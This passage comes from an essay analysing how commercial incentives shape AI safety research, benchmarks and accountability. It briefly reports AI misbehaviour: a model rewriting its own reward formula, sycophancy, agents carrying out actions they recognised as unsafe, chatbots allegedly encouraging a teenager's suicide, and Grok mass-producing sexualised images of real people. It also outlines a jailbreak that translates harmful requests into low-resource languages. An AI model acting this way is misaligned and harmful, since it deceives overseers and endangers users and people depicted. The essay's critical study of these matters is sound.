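Companies devoted twice as large a share of their papers to accuracy as universities did, and inaccuracy is the failure that business customers most readily notice and pay to avoid. Universities devoted almost three times as large a share as companies to misinformation, which mostly harms people other than the customer. The commercial view predicts this pattern, though the evidence comes from only a few dozen papers. Companies and universities published about equally few papers on persuasion, flattery and addictive features, an area where GPT-4o later showed how a popular product could go wrong. None of those papers dealt with addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

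### Why universities neglect much the same topics

Universities don't sell models, so their research gives a rough idea of what researchers study when they have no product to protect. If companies had covered the eight areas at the universities' rate, they would have published about 93 papers on them instead of 67, and about 94% of their work would still have been on something else. Universities neglect these areas too, so commercial motives alone can't explain the neglect.

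Access to data partly explains which problems researchers study. A company can see how millions of people use its model, which failures they report and what its own monitoring finds. Outside researchers have to rely on incidents reported in the press and chat records that are old or heavily summarised. A researcher would need to follow users for months to learn whether a chatbot makes lonely people more dependent on it, but could test a new training method on a freely available model with a standard set of questions. A university researcher who needs to publish therefore has good reason to work on the training method.

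But companies have the data and still publish little about these harms. Strauss and colleagues point out that a company's records may reveal bias, leaks or manipulation that it could be sued over. Similar percentages can therefore have different causes, since universities lack evidence and companies have little reason to share theirs.

Strauss and colleagues also blame a fashionable philosophy concerned with unlikely but catastrophic events, which they say led researchers to see the model itself as the source of danger. In their account, it spread through the companies and later into academia, through centres at Berkeley and Stanford. This may explain the attention to models before release, but it fits the earlier count badly, because researchers who cared only about catastrophe would presumably have written more than two papers on safety by design. The topics that flourished, above all human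 feedback, appealed both to people worried about catastrophe and to people trying to improve a product.

Funding also connects the two groups. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, along with public agencies and charities, supported one of its authors. The paper is critical of tests that companies use, so this money did not lead to favourable findings, but it could still affect which projects begin. Academics also move often between universities and company laboratories, which makes universities an imperfect comparison group.

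### What a count of papers misses

Companies don't publish everything they learn, and what they withhold is unlikely to be random. A paper on defending a model against attack may help attackers, so Delaney and colleagues suspect that robustness gets more attention than its 13% share of papers suggests. Research that makes a model more honest may also make it more useful, which gives a company a reason to keep the research from competitors. Counts of papers may therefore understate how much of the most commercially valuable research companies do, including work on accuracy.

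Google DeepMind published much less on generative AI in 2024 than in 2023. Strauss and colleagues link the drop to reports that it was withholding papers for competitive reasons and to its growing responsibility for Google's Gemini models. But Microsoft and three of the universities also published noticeably less, so secrecy is probably not the whole explanation.

The counts also miss published work. DeepMind has a team for game theory and multi-agent research, and it has released Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation among AI systems. The first count included none of this work, for reasons such as a first author who worked elsewhere or a title without the right keywords, so the 0% for multi-agent safety means that no paper met the rules for inclusion. The second count seems to omit the published InstructGPT paper, which has about 13,000 citations, and includes only an earlier version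 with no recorded citations. Delaney and colleagues also corrected their first version because an error in their code had left out relevant papers.

Some studies fit several categories. In one experiment, a model tried to rewrite the formula for its own reward, so the study could be filed under either power-seeking or model organisms. Moving one such paper into the model-organisms category would double that category's size. Paper counts also measure effort poorly, since a short note counts as much as a year of experiments on a large model.

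These errors could easily change the order of the small topics, but they are unlikely to close the gap between 31 papers on human feedback and three or fewer on each of seven other topics. That gap may not amount to neglect. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long a leading advocate of one approach to safety by design, has moved away from it because it doubted that results would come in time. Delaney and colleagues did not judge how promising each topic was, so their figures show where there is little work but not where more would be worth the money.

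### When a better product scores as a safer one

Even a complete list of research wouldn't show whether models had become safer. Companies usually cite benchmark results as evidence that they have. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined how many safety benchmarks measure something other than a model's general capabilities.

They first gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score based on 12 ordinary benchmarks of skills such as mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. The score is the weighted combination of results that best captures this pattern, found with a statistical method called principal component analysis. It accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' results.

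Ren and colleagues then ranked the same models by capability and by each safety benchmark, arranging the safety scores so that higher meant safer. The correlation between two rankings is 100% if the models come in the same order, zero if the orders are unrelated, and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. They treated anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average.

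| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long passages, used in research on supervising advanced AI | QuALITY | 89% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Quality of conversation | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Equal treatment of groups in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33% |
| Resistance to tricks that people wrote to get around refusals | Human Jailbreaks | −31% |
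| Avoiding ruthless behaviour in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −50% |
| Not repeating the user's own opinion | Sycophancy | −67% |
| Lack of knowledge relevant to biological weapons | WMDP | −88% |

"Safetywashing" found that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks it examined were closely correlated with models' general capability. A company could therefore improve its scores on these just by building a better product. If it trains a larger model on more text because customers want one, the model will probably know more about ethics and repeat fewer misconceptions, whether or not anyone worked on safety. The amount of computing used in training predicted how models ranked on TruthfulQA, which tests for such misconceptions, about as well as capability did. To show that its safety research had helped, the company would have to compare the new score with what an equally capable model would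 normally get.

The choice of formula can decide whether a benchmark has this problem. Good calibration means that a model's confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. A common measure, the Brier score, adds two things together. In simplified form, for a model that always states the same confidence c and is right with probability p, it is

(p − c)² + p(1 − p),

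and lower is better. The first term measures calibration, while the second becomes small when the model is nearly always right. Imagine one model that is right 60% of the time and says so, and another that is right 95% of the time but claims only 85%. The first is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24. The second is badly calibrated and scores about 0.06, which looks much better. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy. A measure based on the first term alone had one of 20.1%.

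A benchmark called BBQ tests for bias by asking questions that the accompanying text doesn't answer, to see whether the model falls back on a stereotype. For comparison, it also asks questions that the text does answer, which mainly test reading. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting results on the second kind as evidence of safety. They also blame researchers, who can describe capability work as safety work to win grants, and whose peers may accept the label because a well-known safety team wrote the paper.

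### Objections and later tests

A safety property can be highly correlated with capability and still be important. If more capable models repeat fewer falsehoods, their users are better off, whatever the company's motive. Ren and colleagues accept that growth will probably solve some problems, and conclude that safety researchers should work on those that remain or get worse. On that reading, their table is a rough guide to which problems the market will deal with unaided. But it can mislead. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a companion post, concedes that a high correlation may only mean that the benchmark fails to capture the danger it is named after, in which case the score would keep rising while the danger remained.

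Newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, so the training could explain some of the correlation, but it is unlikely to explain most of it. Ren and colleagues also tested base models, which have not yet gone through the training that turns them into chatbots, and the correlation was still about 70% for TruthfulQA and 64% for MT-Bench.

Another weakness is that a ranking ignores the size of differences. If ten models score between 50 and 51 out of 100 on a safety test, in exact order of capability, the correlation is 100%, yet the most capable model scores at most one point higher than the least capable. No one could mistake a 20-point gain from a safety method for the effect of greater capability. Ren and colleagues partly allow for this by looking at how steeply safety scores rise with capability.

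A low or negative figure also needs care, because it doesn't show that a benchmark is good. For WMDP, such a figure follows almost directly from the design, since the test counts dangerous knowledge as a fault and more capable models know more.

Two years later, Desai and colleagues ran a larger study with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, and analysed 48 of the benchmarks after dropping unreliable ones. Models' rankings on tests of ethics and bias resembled their rankings on capability tests more than they resembled one another. Accuracy scores on BBQ, often the only measure of bias that companies report with a new model, were more similar to scores on reasoning tests than to scores on other bias tests. In one BBQ question, a man and a woman often go to the gym, and the model is asked which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may name the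 man because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

Tests of refusal were an exception. Models that were better at declining harmful requests tended to be worse at accepting harmless ones, and greater capability did not remove this trade-off. Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks with the same format often gave similar rankings, even when they were meant to measure different things. Some of the overlap between safety and capability may therefore come from how the questions are asked and marked.

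Tests of agents give a less consistent picture. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. Its headline measure, F1, rewards a model for catching unsafe records and for raising few false alarms. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that called every record unsafe would catch all of them, and its F1 would be

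2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) ≈ 0.69.

Five of the 21 real models did worse than this, although all five could tell safe from unsafe to some extent. F1 had a 76% correlation with a test of general knowledge, but the share of harmless records that a model correctly cleared had a correlation of only 16%. As with calibration, whether the same data tracked capability depended on the formula.

Wang and colleagues' figure fell from 85%, when they had tested only nine models, to 16% as they added more. Ren and colleagues had a larger sample of 26 chat models, but their "around half" is still best taken as a rough figure for the benchmarks and models of 2024.

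Many benchmarks also don't measure how serious a failure is. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 79% measured safety only as the share of tests a model passed. An insulting joke and usable instructions for a poison can each count as one failure on such a scale. A company could raise its score by preventing many minor failures that customers dislike without fixing a rare and much worse one.

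The clearest division in these results is between knowing what is safe and acting on it. In 2024, models' ethical knowledge rose with capability, while their flattery got worse. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to behave dangerously, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's general quality and its safety. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models and among the most inclined to misbehave, while Claude 4 Sonnet, also highly capable, did much better. In several of the agent tests covered by *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, some agents recognised an action as unsafe and carried it out anyway.

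## Who benefits when safety is a product feature?

Whoever buys a safety feature also decides, within limits, whom it protects. For example, a company that builds a homework app on a developer's model and sells it to schools chooses how strict the filters are. It knows that teachers will complain if the app blocks too much, while a pupil who gets a cruel answer may tell nobody. The developer's contract makes the company responsible for how it uses the model. The company's terms make the school responsible for supervising pupils, and the school asks parents to sign a form. Pupils don't choose the settings or sign any of these documents. If the app gives a pupil dangerous advice about dieting, the developer, the company and the school can each point to a document that makes somebody else responsible.

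Passing a safety duty from a developer to its customers can be sensible, because the developer can't know every customer's business. A hospital needs a model that will discuss overdoses, while a toymaker needs one that won't. Passing on a duty becomes a problem when it falls to someone who lacks the knowledge or power to carry it out.

### Who answers for harm?

De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, looked at how companies divide these duties in their public statements. They used market share to choose three makers of popular chatbots: OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They searched each company's website through Google for seven words (harm, responsibility, trust, safety, transparency, accountability and mitigation) and collected the top 25 results. They left out duplicates, marketing and anything written by outsiders. The final set, complete by July 2025, had 75 documents: 38 blog-style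 updates, 28 opinion pieces and 9 help or research pages.

Their method, critical discourse analysis, examines how language makes some people seem entitled to make decisions. Two of the researchers drew up labels for the content, such as "Developer Responsibility" and "Enforcement Limitations". Working separately, they tested the labels on a few documents from each company, then revised them. One researcher then applied the labels to the whole set. Other labels marked the texts' methods of argument, including comparisons of AI with nuclear power and aircraft testing.

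The main finding depends on the difference between responsibility, here a duty to prevent future harm, and accountability, a duty to explain and justify harm that has happened. The companies wrote a great deal about responsibility and spread it widely among others. OpenAI called on policymakers to work with AI providers, and Anthropic invited researchers and industry partners to help. Google set rules for its users and warned that people may trust a machine too much. But De and colleagues found that the documents left accountability vague, because they did not make clear who would face consequences when someone was hurt. Google also advised governments to be cautious about new liability rules for AI, and to change the general rules only if thorough research showed that existing law was failing.

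Because this finding is about something missing, it depends heavily on where the researchers looked. Companies are more likely to set out what they owe an injured person in contracts and terms of use than in blog posts, and a search for pages about safety may miss those documents. De and colleagues left out Microsoft because most of its documents addressed other businesses, although a seller probably makes its firmest promises to business customers. Google's search engine also ranked the documents, including Google's own.

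De and colleagues acknowledge that their reading is interpretive and doesn't generalise, and that public statements may differ from what companies do internally. For example, Google wrote that leaving the standards to companies alone would be "undemocratic" for a few uses of AI with very large effects on society. De and colleagues see this as a way for Google to keep its authority over all other uses, but it could also be a plain concession. The study does support the modest conclusion that someone who read these pages would learn much about the companies' precautions and little about who would be accountable for an injury.

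### Business customers and other users

Business customers can get firmer promises. According to one of the documents, OpenAI does not train its models on organisations' data by default. It has trained on data from ordinary ChatGPT accounts unless users switch this off. In 2023 OpenAI also promised to defend business and API customers, but not ordinary subscribers, against copyright claims and to pay the resulting costs. Unlike a bank with a large contract, an ordinary subscriber cannot negotiate such terms and can only accept the standard ones or leave.

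Protection also depends on how a person reaches the model. ChatGPT users get the safeguards OpenAI built into that product. People who use another company's app, which sends their questions to the same model through the API, get the refusals the model learned in training and any safeguards the app's maker added. OpenAI offers API customers a free tool that flags harmful text, but their software has to call it and act on the result. ChatGPT's parental controls don't apply when a teenager talks to an OpenAI model inside a companion app.

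Users may not know which model an app uses, let alone which filters the deployer has switched on, so they can't compare two apps on safety. A business buyer can at least ask for the settings in writing.

### Speakers of other languages

Safety training relies mostly on examples in a few widely used languages, and it doesn't fully carry over to the rest. For *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach machine-translated 520 harmful English requests into other languages, gave them to GPT-4, and translated the answers back. GPT-4 gave harmful help with about 1% of the requests in English, 43% in Scots Gaelic and 53% in Zulu. An attacker who could try several low-resource languages for each request succeeded with 79%.

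These figures describe a model from 2023, and developers have had time to fix this weakness since then. They also measure only how easily someone can get harmful help from the model. A safe product should also give a Zulu speaker sound advice about a medicine and a sensible reply when she is in distress, and measuring that would take a different test.

One plausible reason for the gap is that developers earn little from languages with few paying customers. Another is that these languages have less text to train on and fewer people to rate the answers. Universities have not filled the gap either. In 2025, Yong and other colleagues reviewed nearly 300 publications on language-model safety and found that even widely spoken languages other than English received little attention.

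The attack also weakens the case for saving money by protecting only a developer's main markets. An English speaker with a free translation program can send a request in Zulu as easily as a Zulu speaker can, so the model's safety against this kind of misuse is limited by its least protected language. If the answer helps the user hurt someone, the victim may live anywhere.

### Children and teenagers

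Minors often use chatbots they don't pay for, and they are badly placed to judge how these products affect them. Most of what the public knows about the harms to minors comes from lawsuits.

Character.AI runs a service where people talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued the company in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to one of the characters, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. Other families also sued. In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, a co-defendant that had licensed Character.AI's technology, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury would decide in those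 cases whether the product was defective.

The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged him towards suicide over several months. OpenAI acknowledged at the time that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The following month it introduced parental controls, which let parents link their account to a teenager's, limit the hours of use and receive a warning if the system detects signs of acute distress.

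In its formal answer that November, OpenAI denied that it had caused the death. It argued, among other things, that Adam had broken its terms of use, which required minors to have a parent's consent. A contract term can be a legitimate defence, and a court has to decide how strong it is, but as a safety measure it relies heavily on a distressed 16-year-old following it. The parental controls also leave part of the work to families, and they help only if a parent knows about them and the teenager agrees to link the accounts.

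Both companies changed their products after the lawsuits began, though the suits may not have been the only reason. The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025, and newspapers had covered the deaths widely. There is little sign that paying customers demanded the changes. The teenagers had liked the product enough to use it for hours a day, so measuring user satisfaction would not have revealed the danger.

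### The people in the photographs

Outsiders have the weakest position, and the best-documented case involves Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI makes and runs inside X, his social network. In late December 2025, xAI launched an image-editing feature, and users soon realised they could ask Grok to undress people in photographs, as Harrison Dupré (2026) recounts in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*. The feature was free at first, within daily limits, according to iAfrica's *X Limits Grok Image Generation to Paid Users After Global Backlash*.

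The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the Center classed 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, as sexualised, which implies about 3 million in all. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports its estimate that about 23,000 showed children. That is half a percent of the 4.6 million, so the sample must have contained only about 100 such images. Chance alone could therefore move the estimate by about a fifth in either direction, and the Center used AI to help sort the images, which adds error.

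A more cautious count by The New York Times (2026) still found at least 1.8 million images that most likely sexualised women, or 41% of Grok's posts. Neither figure is a count of victims, since some users may have altered pictures of themselves or of people who do not exist. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which is a firmer claim than the sample supports. But the feature would have done grave harm even if the true number were far lower.

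People without an X account can still be harmed through photographs of them. Harrison Dupré reports that abusers had used the school yearbook and homecoming pictures of one of three teenagers suing in Tennessee. Other plaintiffs say that Grok made naked images from photographs of them as children (Hutchinson, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification*).

### Who paid for Grok's pictures

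At first, users paid nothing for the pictures, but X gained their attention. Musk praised the growth in users while the images spread. He also said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. This put the responsibility on the user at the end of the chain.

On 8 and 9 January X restricted the image tools to paying subscribers. Geo News' *Grok's image generation now available to paid users only* (2026) puts the price at 8 dollars a month or more and reports that purchases inside the X app had risen by 18% by Thursday 8 January. Geo News takes the rise as a sign of demand for the restricted features, but much of it probably came before X introduced the paywall late that day, and the figure can't show what people were buying.

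X later argued that limiting the tools to subscribers would make it easier to hold abusers accountable, and a payment can help to identify a person. But any subscriber could still request the pictures, and the separate Grok app went on making images without a subscription, according to Republic World's *Elon Musk's X Limits Grok Image Generation to Paid Users After Backlash*. For the woman in the photograph, the main change was that X now charged the person abusing her. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake analyst, told the press that Grok was still producing more than 1,500 harmful images an hour.

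### What prompted the fix

Governments had begun to act before the paywall. India's communications ministry told X to make changes or risk losing "safe harbour", the rule that protects platforms from liability for what users post. The European Commission called the images unlawful. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself. On 12 January Ofcom opened a formal investigation, which could lead to a fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue, Mann (2026) reports in *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*.

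By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok altogether. On 14 January California announced an investigation, and X said the same day that it had stopped the Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing. The Independent's *Elon Musk’s X bans Grok AI tool from creating images* quotes X as saying the restriction applied to everyone, "including paid subscribers".

The order of events can't prove which pressure worked. Three American senators had asked Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores, and the press coverage was very negative. Still, nearly all the recorded pressure came from governments, researchers and victims. The reports include no threats by subscribers to leave over the harm to strangers.

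Besides the general ban on such edits, X said it would block Grok from generating images of real people in revealing clothing wherever local law forbids them, according to Hindustan Times' *X says Grok will block bikini-style or revealing clothing image edits*. This block presumably depends on where the request comes from, so it would not protect a woman in a country with a strict law from a man who requests her picture in a country without one.

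The problem continued after January. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that *Wired* found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities, and of an American politician, on Grok's website in June. Instructions for getting round the restrictions were circulating openly. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* reports that in October the company added limits for British users of the separate app, including a block on generating pornography. Ofcom had still not reached a provisional decision. Its investigation had also found a different fault, since corrected by the company, that let accounts without a completed age check see some pornography on X.

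### How the law put a price on the harm

SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, now owns xAI. When SpaceX prepared to go public, it estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at more than 460 million euros, according to Clubic. Months after the harm, the company is starting to count damage to others as a financial risk of its own. The estimate does not mean that victims will receive that sum.

The later legal risk was much larger than the cost of ordinary precautions. Vergnolle cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. Hiring ten more people at half a million dollars each would have cost 5 million dollars, or about 1% of that risk. But more staff alone might have changed little if managers wanted the feature to work as it did. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, claims they did, calling the lack of safety measures "a feature, not a bug".

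Oregon and Virginia sued Musk's businesses on 23 November 2026, alleging that they avoided safeguards when they designed and launched Grok, as Rankin (2026) reports in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*. Both states say the companies misled consumers about Grok's safeguards, according to *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026). This is an awkward way to seek justice for someone who never used Grok, because it makes the case depend partly on what the companies told their customers. Oregon also argues that offering the tool with inadequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice, which addresses the injury more directly. No court has ruled on either claim.

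X's own risk assessments had much the same gap. European law requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services each year. Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports assessed Grok, and that they treated the protection of minors mainly as a matter of checking ages and controlling children's access to the platform. Those controls do not protect a child who appears in someone else's photograph. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk.

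On 2 December 2026, a European Union ban on AI tools that undress people without their consent took effect. HuffPost Greece's *Ευρωπαϊκή Ένωση* (2026) reports that the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta to check that their services no longer offered any banned app. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new rule as much as enforcement of its existing ones. The investigations have moved slowly, which gives her view some support, although a ban is easier to apply than a general duty to assess risks.

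Grok is an extreme case, and it would be wrong to judge every developer by it. One complaint accuses xAI of failing to use "industry-standard guardrails", which implies that other developers did. Those companies also have users who would like such pictures, and the people in the photographs pay them nothing either. Concern for reputation, employees' principles and fear of the law evidently give outsiders some protection. But one company could decline to provide this protection and still reach millions of people.

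### One model, different safeguards

Some differences in what customers can access are deliberate and may serve the public. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is for general release, while Mythos is for customers whom Anthropic trusts with abilities that Fable's safeguards block. OpenAI similarly limits GPT-6 Astra's strongest cyber functions to a small group, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

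The same skills are used for attack and defence. A security engineer may ask a model to find a hole in a hospital's software in order to fix it, while a criminal may type the same words in order to exploit it. The developer can't tell them apart from the request alone, so it looks at who is asking. Defenders would lose a useful tool if it refused everyone, but helping everyone would also help criminals.

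This arrangement turns a powerful defensive tool into a club good, and the developer decides who may join. A large bank with a security department can prove who it is, but this may be harder for a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used piece of free software, or for a hospital in a country where the developer has no office. The developer also has a commercial reason to favour its best customers, and an outsider it refuses has little chance of appeal.

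The benefits can still spread far beyond the club. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to an early Mythos model so they could find and fix weaknesses in important software. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, which supports free software that much of the internet runs on. One early discovery was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

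Suppose one of these partners finds a security flaw in software on a billion devices. Only the company's engineers used the restricted model, but everyone who installs the fix is safer, including people who have never heard of Anthropic. Access to the model is a club good, but the fix is close to a public good if the software's maker provides updates for free.

The repair still has to reach users. An old phone may no longer receive updates, and a factory may run the same program for years because stopping the machines is expensive. Publishing a repair can put these users in more danger for a time, since an attacker can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. The number of affected machines repaired before anyone attacked them would therefore be a better measure of the public benefit than the number of flaws the partners find.

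Glasswing is also good business. The partners protect their own products, some of them sell security services, and Anthropic shows its strongest model to some of the largest buyers in the world. These commercial interests don't make the repairs less useful to people outside the project, but they do suggest that the programs the chosen organisations own or depend on will get attention first.

### What companies give away

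Much of the companies' safety work reaches people who never buy anything from them, which is the best reply to the critics. OpenAI and DeepMind published the method behind RLHF, and any laboratory can use it. Companies have also released working tools. In 2023 Meta published Llama Guard, a model that labels conversations as safe or unsafe, and Google followed with ShieldGemma. Both are open-weight, so anyone can download the trained models and run them on their own machines, subject to the licence.

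OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, is more flexible. Its user writes a policy in ordinary language, such as a ban on extreme dieting tips in a forum for teenagers. The model takes the policy and a post, reasons about whether the post breaks the policy, and returns a verdict with an explanation. If the forum's rules change, it can edit the policy without training a new model. A small charity can therefore have a custom filter without paying a cloud company for each message, though it still needs a powerful enough computer and someone who can run it.

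Anthropic has released Petri, a program that uses one AI model to hold many test conversations with another and look for deception, flattery and other bad behaviour. According to Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute used an early version to build some of its tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is better evidence of public value than a count of downloads, which doesn't show who downloaded the program or whether they used it.

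Companies usually keep to themselves the parts of their safety work that are closest to their products. Anthropic has published papers on its Constitutional Classifiers, which block attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden answers, and on Clio, a system that looks for patterns of misuse across many conversations. Outsiders can copy the ideas, but they do not get the classifiers that guard Claude or the conversations that Clio analyses. Anthropic has decent reasons to withhold both, since attackers could practise on the classifiers and users expect privacy, but outside researchers lose evidence about harm as a result.

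A free tool protects people only if the company running the product chooses to use it. This limits the benefit of free tools most for third parties. The makers of Grok already had a way to recognise sexualised pictures, and a free classifier would have saved them money only if they had intended to block such pictures. Free tools can make a real difference for a careful deployer with a small budget, because it already wants to protect its users and cost is the obstacle.

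## What do companies do when safety costs them revenue?

If companies do safety work only because it helps sales, we would expect them to stop whenever it costs more than it earns. It would be evidence against that view if a company spends heavily on a precaution its customers never asked for, and evidence for it if a company drops a precaution because of pressure from competitors.

Both kinds of evidence can mislead. A safeguard might cost a developer $10 million in lost sales, but also win $2 million from cautious customers, save $5 million in expected legal costs and keep researchers who would cost $4 million to replace. The developer would come out $1 million ahead, though an outsider who saw only the lost sales would call it a sacrifice. The most informative cases are ones where the company could foresee a large cost and had few hidden gains to offset it. OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering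 version of GPT-4o is a weak test by that standard, because any seller has reason to withdraw a product with an obvious fault.

When a company drops a costly precaution, its motives are also unclear. Where safety depends on the least careful developer, a precaution that rivals won't match does little good, so even a company that sincerely wants to protect the public may drop it. Promises are the weakest evidence of motive, because a company gets credit for them immediately but bears the cost only if it keeps them.

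### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team to work on "superalignment", the problem of getting AI systems much smarter than people to follow human intentions. Two senior researchers, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, led it. OpenAI said in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) would not be enough, because it relies on people being able to judge a system's work. OpenAI planned to build an AI researcher about as good as a human one, then use vast amounts of computing power to run it on the problem. It gave itself four years and promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

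OpenAI's research on how to control a superintelligent machine was close to a pure public good. No customer needed to do this in 2023, and OpenAI planned to share the results widely, including for use on other developers' models. OpenAI could have used the same computers for its products.

OpenAI's promise of computing power to its safety team was smaller than it sounded, since it covered a fifth of what the company had secured by July 2023 and none of what it would buy later. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in the first year, doubled that every year, and gave the team 5 units a year for four years, the team's share would fall from 5% to about 0.6%. Nobody told the team how the 20% would be calculated. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a person familiar with the team's work who thought the pledge could mean 20% every year, 5% every year, or 1 or 2%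 a year for three years and the bulk in the last year.

Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to 20%. It received a share of the ordinary quarterly budget, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for more between budgets. The *New Yorker* later reported, according to Tech Brew, that the team got about 1 to 2%, on the oldest hardware. The researchers published some work, including experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but the shortage of computing power held up their more ambitious ideas. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

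On the loosest reading, providing 1 or 2% in the first year did not break the promise, because OpenAI could make up the difference in later years, but it closed the team before then. OpenAI had also said it expected other teams to contribute, so their computing might count towards the total. It didn't respond to Kahn, and his account mentions no contribution from other teams.

The team may also have been short for reasons other than pressure to release products. In November 2023 Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, who then returned. The team lost the only person with enough influence to argue for its share. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after this quarrel, though another said the team had been short from the start. After Leike left, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also described a different approach to research, with more testing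 of models under development and less theoretical work on future ones. That may have been an honest scientific judgement, but it also moved effort from a problem customers did not yet have to the models OpenAI was about to sell.

OpenAI benefited early from the pledge, which advertised how seriously it took the danger and came with an invitation for researchers to apply for jobs. Not delivering hurt the researchers whose projects stalled and everyone who might have used the results. Outsiders were unlikely to learn of the failure sooner, because departing employees had to sign agreements that let OpenAI take back their shares if they criticised it. Altman said he had not known about this term and that OpenAI had never enforced it. Kahn's sources all spoke anonymously, which makes their account harder to check, but they agreed on the main point. The episode fits the commercial view well.

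### Anthropic's promise to stop

Anthropic had made a more demanding promise in September 2023, which was to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It dropped this promise on 24 February 2026, when its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect.

When Anthropic announced the change, it said the old policy had pushed it to develop filters against chemical and biological weapons, which it switched on in May 2025 at what it calls a reasonable cost. Safeguards for more dangerous models would have been much harder. For example, Anthropic cites a report by the research institute RAND, which found that nobody can yet secure a model against the most capable state attackers and that doing so will probably take help from national security agencies.

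The table sets Anthropic's own plans beside its recommendations for the industry:

| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all leading developers |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as today's | Make a strong case that individuals and small teams are not much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
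| AI helps expert teams make new weapons far more destructive than COVID-19 | Extend protections of the same strength to more uses, and advise policymakers | Make a strong case that covers well-resourced attackers too, probably with much better security |
| AI systems with wide access carry out sabotage | Publish their abilities, how Anthropic monitors them and the overall risk | Make a strong case that they will not do so |
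| AI automates the work of large research teams | Research better security, log and check its own development work, and submit reports to outside review | Make a strong case that users, staff and the AI itself will not cause a catastrophe |

Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard for the first and third dangers. It promises less on new weapons and automated research than it believes the world needs.

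Anthropic would still delay a model in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, though Anthropic itself judges whether the lead is large enough. The second is when every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, in which case Anthropic would wait until it had done as well. If even one competitor cannot show this, the second commitment does not apply. Anthropic also promises a serious effort to match any rival's better safeguard that it could adopt at similar cost, though it would not necessarily delay a model to do so.

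Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the retreat by saying that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", according to Futurism. On this argument, a developer that paused alone would also lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that it had hoped to use its danger levels to persuade governments and competitors to act, but its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed one. Without that evidence, it had a weak case for asking others to stop.

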